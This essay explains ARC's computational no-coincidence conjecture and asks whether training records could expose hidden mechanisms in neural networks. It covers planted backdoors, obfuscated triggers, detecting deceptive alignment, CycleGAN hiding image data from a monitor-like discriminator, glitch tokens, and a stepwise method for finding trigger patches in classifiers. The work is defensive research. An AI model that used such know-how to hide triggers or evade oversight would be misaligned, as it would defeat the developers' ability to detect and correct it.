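Suppose a network contains a mechanism that no efficient algorithm can find. There might still be a short explanation of it that anyone could check if given it, or there might be no such explanation. Research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) depends on explanations existing, at least for behaviour that would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. In 2023, ARC researchers turned this belief into a precise conjecture about a simple kind of circuit, which Eric Neyman presented in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture appears to be still open as of October 2026. Even if it is true, it doesn't rule out hidden mechanisms, because an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it.

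### Coincidences and reasons

Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π in the long run, though nobody has proved it. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements*, justifies such beliefs using the principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen only for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the first million digits, its count would be about 33 standard deviations above what random digits would give. Nobody can see any reason for one digit to be more common than another in π, so mathematicians expect them all to be equally common.

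An explanation does not have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1, and below 100 the count is 13 to 11. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved.

Some truths also need no explanation. The physicist Freeman Dyson, answering a question from the website Edge, proposed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that nobody can prove this. For 50-digit numbers there are about five pairs to compare, and each has roughly a 1 in 10⁴⁹ chance of matching. We would expect no matches by chance, so their absence isn't a coincidence.

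Gowers applies his principle only to statements that are sufficiently natural. Without a limit like this, the principle would fail, since many small programs stop after exactly 100 steps for no reason beyond the steps themselves. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, prefers to compare how unlikely a coincidence is with the length of its description. A ten-bit description can pick out any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will happen by luck. But if each has a one-in-a-billion chance, luck is a poor explanation for any of them happening.

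By this standard, a network may mislabel one photograph for no particular reason, but there must be a reason if it reverses its answer whenever the input contains a valid digital signature.

### The conjecture

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

For n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all 30-bit strings at random, each of these inputs would have a chance of 1 in 1,024 of producing an output ending in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is about

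(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024),

or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

That chance is tiny, but there are also very many circuits. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits and is one of 40,320 possible kinds. With n = 10, there are more than 10^4,600 ways to choose the gates, so some of these circuits should have P by luck. With n = 20, the chance falls to about 1 in 10^455,000 and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so we should not expect any to have P by luck.

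Circuits with P do exist at every size, though. One of them simply flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture claims that every circuit with P has some feature that would help to explain it. More exactly, it claims that there is an efficient algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

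1. For every circuit C that has P, there is an advice string, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice may show only that P would be unsurprising, without proving that the circuit has P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. With n = 10, the scrambled part has only 1,024 inputs that end in ten zeros, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten zeros again. About 37% of such circuits have P by luck. A verifier that cannot identify them has to accept the whole group, including the 63% that lack P. This is acceptable because hardly any random circuits leave their first n bits unchanged.

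### Why 99% and not 100%

If V accepted only circuits with P, the advice would amount to a proof of P. If every circuit with P had a short proof of it, that would imply something most complexity theorists think is false.

For any logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first n bits solve the puzzle, and otherwise flips the last n bits. If the puzzle has a solution, an input that starts with that solution and ends in n zeros comes out unchanged, so the circuit lacks P. If the puzzle has no solution, the final n zeros always turn into ones, so the circuit has P. A short proof that the circuit has P would therefore be a short proof that the puzzle has no solution.

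NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. Whether a puzzle has a solution is a question in NP, because the solution itself is the proof. If every unsolvable puzzle also had a short proof that it was unsolvable, NP and coNP would be the same class. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a verifier that never makes a mistake exists. So the 100% version of the conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP.

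With 99%, the verifier's task is easier because it only has to recognise, with help, that a circuit isn't a typical random one. It can accept all the circuits built from puzzles just because they leave their first 2n bits unchanged.

### Versions that failed

The Alignment Research Center first considered circuits that output a single bit, and treated always outputting 1 as the coincidence. But ordinary gates lose information, and deep random circuits made of them mostly give the same answer to every input, so always outputting 1 is not surprising. The verifier could also do without advice by testing the circuit on a few inputs.

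The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer helps, since with n = 100 even a random function would output all zeros only about once in 10³⁰ tries. The circuits still tended to be constant, but reversible gates fix that because they can't lose information. The choice of reversible gates also matters. A Toffoli gate flips one bit only when two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros input to itself. No such circuit has P, so the conjecture would be vacuously true.

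The calculation of e^(−2ⁿ) treats a random reversible circuit as a random shuffle. Gowers conjectured that deep enough circuits look like random shuffles to every efficient observer. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes this as wide open, partly because a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem (where P is a class of questions, not the property used here). The no-coincidence conjecture needs much less. Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent. By a standard argument, near-independence between pairs of outputs implies that at most about one circuit in 2ⁿ has P. Hilton wrote that ARC would probably have had to abandon the no-coincidence conjecture if P had turned out to be common.

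### Attempts to strengthen it or refute it

De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025) shows how to raise the 99% figure, given an extra assumption. A false alarm is a circuit that lacks P but that V accepts with some advice. The advice and an input that violates P together prove that a circuit is a false alarm, so recognising false alarms is a problem in NP. A standard result then gives an efficient translation that turns every false alarm into a circuit without P, and every other circuit into a circuit with P.

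The improved verifier checks advice about both the circuit and its translation. A circuit with P passes both checks. A false alarm passes both only if its translation is a false alarm too. De Bona assumes that at least some fixed share of false alarms fail the second check. If the share is a tenth, 44 rounds reduce the false alarms from 1% of circuits to less than 0.01%.

If each translation squares the size of the circuit, after 44 rounds the advice's length could grow to its original value raised to the power of about 18 trillion. This length is still polynomial for any fixed error rate. Hilton sees no particular reason to believe De Bona's assumption, but he finds the strengthened conjecture plausible anyway, so the result hardly changes his confidence.

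De Bona is inclined to think that the conjecture is false, but he shows why nobody is likely to refute it soon. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because there may be no way to rule out that some circuit has the property P by chance.

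In the undated notes *refuting NCP*, awestover tries to refute the principle, expecting it to hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. The notes consider random logic puzzles with so many constraints that almost none has a solution. Proofs that a particular puzzle is unsolvable are usually exponentially long, at least in the proof systems that people have analysed. But being unsolvable is normal for these puzzles, so it isn't a coincidence that needs an explanation. The notes also consider other candidates but don't find a counterexample.

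There is also a little experimental evidence. Neyman reports that ARC randomly sampled small reversible circuits that have P, and that the reason each one had P was obvious from looking at it. This is mildly encouraging, but small circuits have little room for a reason that isn't obvious.

### Random neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for random neural networks that could replace these circuits. The networks' outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent, or the same kind of problem arises as with circuits that compute constants.

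Whether a network qualifies depends on its activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies to its weighted sum. If two inputs have correlation k at one layer of a very wide random network, their correlation at the next layer is

(a₀² + 1!·a₁²k + 2!·a₂²k² + …) / (a₀² + 1!·a₁² + 2!·a₂² + …),

where the numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on depend only on the activation function. The first of them, a₀, is the function's average output when its input follows the standard bell curve. If a₀ is not zero, even unrelated inputs become correlated. For ReLU units, a correlation of 0 rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep ReLU network with random weights therefore gives almost the same output for every input of a given length.

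If a₀ is zero, the correlation between distinct inputs shrinks towards zero instead. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, among non-linear activation functions, this happens exactly when the average output is zero. The S-shaped tanh function meets this condition. ReLU meets it if 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from its output, and small correlations then shrink by about a quarter per layer.

Their version of the conjecture uses random tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As printed, this version seems to contain a slip. With n = 10, there are 1,024 inputs, each with about a 1 in 1,024 chance of making every output negative. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have the property by chance. No verifier could accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random ones. In his 2025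 talk, Aaronson uses 2n input bits and n outputs instead, which lowers the chance that a random network has the property to about e^(−2ⁿ).

A bigger difficulty is the dependence between outputs. The theorem shows only that it shrinks polynomially as the network gets wider, while for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. A network might have to be exponentially wide to match that. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true, and the conjecture concerns untrained networks with random weights.

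In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) propose a "principle of explanatory optimism" for trained networks and argue that attempts to reverse-engineer networks can succeed only if it holds. The principle concerns explanations that people can extract and understand. ARC asks only for explanations that an algorithm can use, and it doesn't think it is safe to assume that people could follow them.

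### When the key is the explanation

The conjecture only requires that good advice exists, so obfuscation does not necessarily refute it, even though an obfuscator is designed to remove every visible reason for what a program does.

Suppose an attacker builds a circuit that always flips at least one of its last n bits, using a keyed pseudorandom function of the other bits to choose which. Any input that ends in n zeros then comes out with at least one 1 among its last n bits, so the circuit has P. The attacker obfuscates the circuit and publishes the result. The advice could be the original circuit, including the key, and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier would repeat the obfuscation, check that it gives the published circuit, and see from the original why P holds. Hardly any random circuits could be produced this way, so a verifier that accepts such advice would rarely accept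 a random circuit.

Nobody could feasibly produce that advice without the attacker's notes, so the conjecture could be true even if cryptographically hidden mechanisms were very common. The same is true of the planted backdoor that checks for a secret seed. It would be an outrageous coincidence for a random-looking 256-bit number to have a 128-bit seed, and the seed is the explanation.

The advice might not even mention P. Fewer than 1% of random circuits have a description at least ten bits shorter than the circuit. A verifier could therefore accept any circuit that comes with a program that quickly prints it and is at least ten bits shorter. If the attacker had generated all the obfuscator's random choices from a short seed, the published circuit would have such a program, and the verifier would accept the circuit even though the program doesn't explain why it has P. ARC acknowledges that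 valid advice may not point to any meaningful structure, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

### An explanation that leaves out the trigger

In the neural network version, Aaronson uses an all-negative output to represent a catastrophic action, so a network with the property never takes that action. The conjecture doesn't guarantee the verifier a developer would like, which would accept safe networks and reject any network with a hidden trigger.

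If we alter the circuit that flips every bit so that a single secret input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros, the circuit no longer has P. The verifier could accept this altered circuit and still satisfy both conditions, because it only has to reject 99% of random circuits and the altered circuit is nothing like a random one. Trained networks are also far from random, so such a verifier might accept many of them whether or not they had triggers.

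ARC mainly wants to explain why a trained network has a low loss, which is surprising because random networks don't. A network's behaviour on a rare trigger contributes almost nothing to its average loss. Suppose the loss on each input lies between 0 and 1, and the trigger appears once in a trillion inputs. Changing what the network does on the trigger then changes the average loss by at most a trillionth, so an explanation could account for the loss to nine decimal places without including the trigger.

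A complete explanation of the low loss would, however, have to include any mechanism that sometimes helps on the training data. An explanation that omits a trigger could still be useful for dynamic detection. ARC hopes to flag inputs on which a network's behaviour has a different cause from the one that operated in training. Behaviour that the explanation doesn't cover would stand out, but only to someone who already had the explanation.

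### What a refutation would mean

Neyman acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Aaronson is sceptical too. He suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be completely inscrutable.

The earlier count suggests how that could happen, since most large circuits that compute a given function are badly tangled. If a tangled circuit only flips every bit, a few test inputs reveal that. A harder case would be a circuit that has P even though its outputs pass every feasible test of randomness. If someone builds such a circuit from a key, their notes can serve as advice. But the conjecture also covers circuits that nobody built, and some of those might have P for a reason too long to write down.

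Other doubts concern the general principle. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger writes in *Opinion 90* that most mathematicians take for granted that every coincidence has a reason, a belief he calls unproved and unprovable. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) uses results from complexity theory to argue that the usual picture of how mathematicians find reasons is unreasonable. Long proofs are less of a problem for ARC's version of the principle, though, because its advice can be much weaker than a proof.

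ARC says that a refutation of the conjecture might make it give up the belief that networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson go further and say that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that people should expect to find them inside AI models. That seems too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with P. A single family of exceptions would refute it, and those exceptions might be circuits that no efficient process ever produces. Training is an efficient process, so any mechanism it creates has a history that someone could have recorded.

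## Would a record of the training run expose a hidden mechanism?

A firm that plants a backdoor keeps its records secret, but a developer who trains a network honestly can log everything, including the data, the initial weights, every random choice and the weights after each step. Somebody might find a hidden mechanism in this record even if nobody could find it in the finished weights.

ARC suggests that information about the training process might make it feasible to detect deceptive alignment even in the worst case. It bases this on its own backdoor theorem, whose construction fails against a defender who has the attacker's key. In an ordinary training run, nobody could withhold such a key from the developer.

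### When the defender has the attacker's notes

ARC proposes studying this question with a version of its backdoor game in which the defender also receives a full trace of the attacker's computation. The trace represents the training record.

Taken literally, this game looks easy for the defender, because the trace contains the honest function. The defender can run both functions on the suspect input and see whether they disagree. A real training log has no equivalent of the honest function. It contains thousands of earlier, less capable networks, but none of them shows what a sound version of the final network would do. ARC also suggests requiring the honest function to come from a dataset, or limiting the attacker's compute. Either change would bring the game closer to real training.

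Someone reading the attacker's notes could also tell which number is the key, but a training log would not label it. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps on a trillion weights somehow formed a 128-bit key and stored it in neighbouring weights. The full log would contain 10¹⁷ numbers. Testing every position would take a huge amount of computation, but far less than testing all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. If the key were instead spread over thousands of weights in an unknown code, an investigator would have no list of positions to test.

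Keeping the log is the easier part. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, a snapshot takes 2 terabytes, so saving every thousandth step of a 100,000-step run takes 200 terabytes. The developer can rerun the steps in between if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable.

In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, written as a personal view, an ARC researcher treats watching the training run as necessary. If obfuscation can hide how a finished network works, then analysing its weights is hopeless in the worst case. The plan is to build an explanation during training, adding to it each time the network learns something, such as a fact about chemistry or a rule of thumb for Go. The researcher thinks all these facts can probably be extracted during training, even if nobody could extract them afterwards.

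### Searching for the model and its explanation together

Christiano argued for this in 2022 in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* He assumes a formal definition of explanations and an algorithm that checks how good an explanation is. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, and a developer could run the search alongside training. Whether the search can keep up with training depends on how the training works.

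Suppose first that a trainer uses random search, trying random weights until some fit the data, and that about one setting in a million does. Picking out that setting takes about 20 bits of information. If the resulting model has an explanation of at most 20 bits, someone can find it by checking all 20-bit strings, which also takes about a million tries. So finding the explanation takes no more tries than finding the model, provided the explanation is no longer than the model's description. For GPT-3, an early large language model, the explanation could have as many as 175 billion parameters.

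Local search starts from some weights, tries small random changes and keeps one that lowers the loss. Suppose that each improvement takes a million tries, about as many as guessing 20 bits, and that training needs 1,000 improvements, or a billion tries in all. Guessing all 20,000 bits at once would take about 10⁶⁰²⁰ tries. An explanation of the model can be updated after each improvement in no more tries than training used only if a correction of at most 20 bits is enough. This condition is a stronger assumption than the argument for random search needed, because the final model might have a short explanation that has little in common with the explanation of the model one step earlier.

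Gradient descent is harder to analyse, because the loss guides it to networks that random tries would never find. A search for explanations would need similar guidance, so partly right explanations would have to score better than wrong ones. Christiano thinks that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too. This looks like the weakest step. The secret parities that gradient descent fails to learn also have a score that is easy to compute, but partly right answers score no better than wrong ones.

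Christiano acknowledges that an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, a simple rule determines whether each cell on a grid lives or dies from the state of the cell and its eight neighbours. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but some regularity on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano responds with the example of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders can cause a noticeable regularity on a random grid only if they often form by chance, so a search with as much computing power as the simulation should also find them. He concludes that explaining a model plausibly takes no more computation than finding and running it. But this argument depends on the pattern appearing often, so it offers little help with a trigger that never appears during training.

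### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to find out how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that analysing the network's structure can always do at least as well. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For any network design, there should be an estimator that takes the weights, an explanation not much longer than the weights, a question about the network and a tolerance ε. The estimator must meet three conditions:

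1. It takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error, averaged over randomly chosen questions, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves with that many inputs.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The questions have to be random because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

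ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, while a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the structural analysis provides no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like the tested ones. Good behaviour in tests therefore barely changes the estimate unless there is an explanation for it, which is sensible for a network that might contain a trigger.

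Knowing a circuit's structure can also reduce the computation needed to estimate how often it outputs 1. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits, but only the first ten determine its output. If 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1, the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. An explanation that identifies those ten bits lets the estimator get the exact answer by checking every combination, while sampling needs about 10,000 inputs to distinguish 49% from 50% with any confidence.

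The record argument can be stated as a "train and explain" conjecture. The conjecture is that every training algorithm that turns a random seed into weights has a matching explaining algorithm, which turns the same seed into a good enough explanation in about the same time. The seed fixes all the random choices, so the explaining algorithm can reconstruct the whole run. If the conjecture is true, training and explaining a network might take roughly twice as much computation as training it alone.

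ARC points out that the record may contain information that nobody could verify from the weights. For example, a trainer might draw a million random networks and keep the one with the most extreme average output, which would typically be about five standard deviations from the mean. Someone who watched the selection would know why the average was so unusual, but couldn't give a short argument that others could check. They could only assert that the network was an unlucky draw, and the estimator would have to use that assertion without verifying it.

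### Results for random networks

So far, ARC's strongest results are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, with random weights. The average is over inputs drawn from a bell curve, and the method doesn't run the network on any of them.

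The algorithm describes how the numbers in one layer vary, then uses that description to work out one for the next layer. Tracking only each unit's average soon becomes inaccurate, so the algorithm also tracks how pairs of units vary together and, for more precision, similar statistics for groups of three or four.

For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which makes it n times faster when n is large. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε to be small enough. They also compared the algorithm with sampling on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using the same amount of computation for both. The algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four.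 With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked groups of four units.

The results for rare events are more relevant to hidden triggers. Someone who runs a network on 5,695 inputs will probably not see an event that happens once in 570,000. Wu and colleagues used a similar amount of computing to estimate the probability of such events with a relative error below 30%. But the events were outputs above a threshold in random networks, and nothing had made them hard to find.

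ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a method for updating the explanation after each gradient step. Training can make particular interactions among many units important, and the current algorithm would ignore them. One idea is to treat the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, but ARC points out that if a network began by applying a one-way function to its own weights, a compact description of the weights might be less useful than a compact description of the function's output.

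Progress on trained networks has been slow, though in 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer where training adjusts only the layer after it. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters. In its 2026 overview, ARC also says it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure and turning it into useful advice for an estimator. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve the algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

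### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had come to doubt its plan. In a series of posts that ARC recommends, he gives the ambitious version of the plan almost no chance of success.

Matolcsi's main worry is about facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so a search of its weights will find no deeper reason. An explanation of the model has to take some facts like this as given. But if it also took "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it would be useless against deception, and Matolcsi sees no clear way to separate the facts that can be taken as given from those that need explaining.

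He also doubts that the search would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception. Deception poses a separate problem, because a model that behaves well and later misbehaves, both in order to gain power, has in a sense acted for the same reason throughout. Matolcsi recalls having no answer when outsiders asked the more basic question of what kind of object an explanation would be.

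Matolcsi also objects that developers often continue training from an older model, and nobody may have built up an explanation while that model was training. As he understood it, ARC thought this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask a company to start again from scratch. A complete log of the old run might make this less serious, since someone could replay the run, but the replay would take about as much compute as the original training.

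In 2026 someone who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, replied in the comments that ARC had previously imagined a single estimator G(X | π), which uses an explanation π to estimate a quantity X. ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computing allowed. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, π would have roughly a trillion parameters and describe the structure that training added. π could leave out endless unimportant details, because an estimator with a larger m could work them out when needed. On this view, nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation.

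The reply also distinguishes computation from data. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. It would accept only facts about the outside world without explanation, preferring the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

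This is a clear improvement on having no rule, but it makes the earlier steps harder, as the reply acknowledges. It can also miss triggers, because the explanation only has to answer typical questions, and a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself. How a network responds to one particular 128-bit string is such a question, and nobody would think to ask it without already suspecting that string.

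In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as a bet that good explanations exist and a bet that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena they explain. He strongly expects the first to be true but gives the second less than a 50–50 chance. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

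### Two reasons for the same answer

Even with a full record, a developer would have to work out whether a network's good behaviour on a given input happened for a good reason. ARC asks whether an efficient algorithm can always distinguish two mechanisms that lead to the same output. Its motivating example is a camera that is supposed to show safe, happy people. A model might predict smiling faces because the people really are happy, or because someone will tamper with the camera.

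The hardest example Christiano has found is Fermat's test for primes, which checks the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. Every prime passes, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of a. The smallest, 561, passes because of a coincidence among its factors, 3, 11 and 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

Better tests can tell these cases apart. The Rabin–Miller test also checks intermediate powers. For n = 561 and a = 2, the 140th power leaves a remainder of 67, and squaring 67 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could leave a remainder of 1 when squared, so 561 is not prime. Nobody knows how to turn Fermat's test into a better one automatically. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found a fast and reliable test in the 1970s. Gradient descent might similarly learn the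 weaker test without anyone being able to find the stronger one.

Another of Christiano's examples is matching workers to jobs. A table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a random number where the worker can do the job and zero elsewhere. The table's determinant, a number that a computer can calculate quickly, is almost certainly non-zero if every worker can have a different suitable job, and is zero otherwise. The determinant therefore indicates whether such an assignment exists, but calculating it doesn't produce one, just as Fermat's test can show that a number has factors without finding them.

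Christiano knew of no counterexample to the claim that clearly different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering. If the claim is false, a complete training record might not help, because investigators would lack an efficient algorithm for telling the mechanisms apart, not information.

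### A logged tangle and a lock without a code

The argument that a training record would expose a hidden mechanism is strongest when many small steps have tangled the network. Suppose someone obfuscates a reversible circuit with a million local rewrites. Recovering the original from the result alone may be infeasible, but anyone with a log of the rewrites can undo them in reverse order in a million easy steps.

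Gradient descent also moves in small steps, and a log lets a developer return to any of them. But unlike a rewrite, a training step usually changes what the network computes. Undoing the training returns the network to random weights, which removes its abilities along with whatever made it hard to read. To get a readable version of the final network, someone would have to update a readable copy at each training step, deciding how much of the update changed the function and how much only rearranged it. This is essentially the inductive step that ARC is missing.

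Developers can already use the log in a more modest way, but only after someone has found a trigger. They can test the trigger on saved snapshots to find out when the behaviour appeared. With 100 snapshots, about seven tests are enough if the behaviour appeared once and stayed. They can then examine the data and updates from that part of the run.

The record argument fails when a structure exists simply because there are more possible inputs than outputs, like the collisions in a frozen random layer. Suppose the electronic door lock scrambles 300-bit codes into 256 bits, and its stored value was set by coin flips instead of computed from a master code. About 2⁴⁴ codes, or 18 trillion, should still open the door, because there are 2⁴⁴ times as many codes as scrambled values. Nobody generated any of them, so even a perfect log of the lock's manufacture would not contain one.

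Such a lock would also be nearly useless as a hidden mechanism. As with the collisions, ordinary inputs are unrelated to the random draw, so each has only about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of opening the lock.

A mechanism like Fermat's test would not have this limitation, because its output depends on the factors of the number it is given, and ordinary encrypted messages often contain numbers that nobody can factor. The hidden structure is in the input, so the training log could not contain it. If a network's good and bad behaviour depended on a property like that, a developer would need an efficient way to tell the two mechanisms apart on each new input. Such a method exists for prime numbers, but nobody knows whether one always exists.

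## What hidden behaviour has ordinary training been seen to produce?

Ordinary training has produced several kinds of behaviour that nobody intended and that people at first overlooked. No known case meets the definition of a hidden mechanism, because someone with the weights and modest computing power can usually find the behaviour. The cases still give some idea of what behaviour can end up hidden when nobody is trying to hide it, and how well hidden it is.

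### A photograph inside a map

CycleGAN, a 2017 method, learns to turn one kind of picture into another without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Part of the loss penalises generated pictures that a further network can tell from real ones. The rest penalises differences between a photograph x and G(F(x)), the photograph G reconstructs from F's map, and does the same for maps.

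These demands conflict, because many different photographs should give the same map. A map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, yet the reconstructed photographs got such details right. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map was plain grey there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

F had learned to store the missing details in the map as faint variations in shade. If each pixel can take any of five neighbouring grey levels without anyone noticing, a 256 by 256 pixel picture can carry about 150,000 extra bits. Chu and colleagues made the signal visible by increasing the contrast, which revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked blank.

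Nobody intended the network to hide a signal, but doing so reduced the training loss. The network that judged realism acted a little like a monitor, because outputs containing the signal still had to pass as realistic.

The signal was fragile: adding random noise of about three grey levels out of 256, or saving the map as a JPEG, spoiled the reconstruction almost as badly as adding much stronger noise. The code was also simple enough to separate into parts. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph at one place, then at another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees.

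So the photograph was hidden from people who looked at the map, but anyone with the weights could decode it using G. Other researchers soon used the effect deliberately. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey of methods for hiding data in pictures, describes a scheme built on CycleGAN.

### Words that training skipped

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually choose the vocabulary by running a separate program on a smaller body of text. A username that is common in that text may be almost absent from the data that trains the model, so the model has a token for it but has learned next to nothing about it. Rumbelow and Watkins drew attention to such "glitch tokens" in 2023, the most famous of which is SolidGoldMagikarp. Putting a glitch token into a prompt can make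 a model produce garbled or invented answers.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. In many models, each token has its own input weights, which the loss can change only when the token appears in the training text. If it never appears, those weights stay at their small starting values or shrink towards zero under weight decay. Land and Bartolo therefore ranked the tokens by the size of these weights and tested the most suspicious 2%. For models that use the same weights for input and output, they instead ranked tokens by how closely they resembled ones known to be unused. They tested each token with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and confirmed it as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%.

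| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

GPT-J reuses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, which probably explains its higher count of under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX has very few, probably in part because its vocabulary and training text came from the same dataset. For OLMo, a model with public training data, Land and Bartolo also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 under-trained ones. Of these, 175 were in the top 2%, so testing only that group missed few.

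Weight decay would erode an unused mechanism, but here it leaves a mark that makes the neglected tokens easy to spot. Training left the model's response to these tokens undetermined rather than building the odd behaviour, and the search was easy because a vocabulary is short. A trigger made of ten ordinary tokens would be much harder to find, because it would be one of about 10⁴⁷ possibilities and the weights of the individual tokens would look normal.

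### Small patches that fool clean classifiers

An attacker can plant a trigger in an image classifier by adding a sticker to some training pictures and mislabelling them. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for similar triggers in 56 models that other people had trained on clean data and put online. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

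Their search works like training, except that it changes the input while the weights stay fixed:

1. Paste a patch onto a sample of pictures.
2. Compute a loss that is high if the network does not give the wanted wrong answer, or if the patch is too large.
3. Change the patch slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeat.

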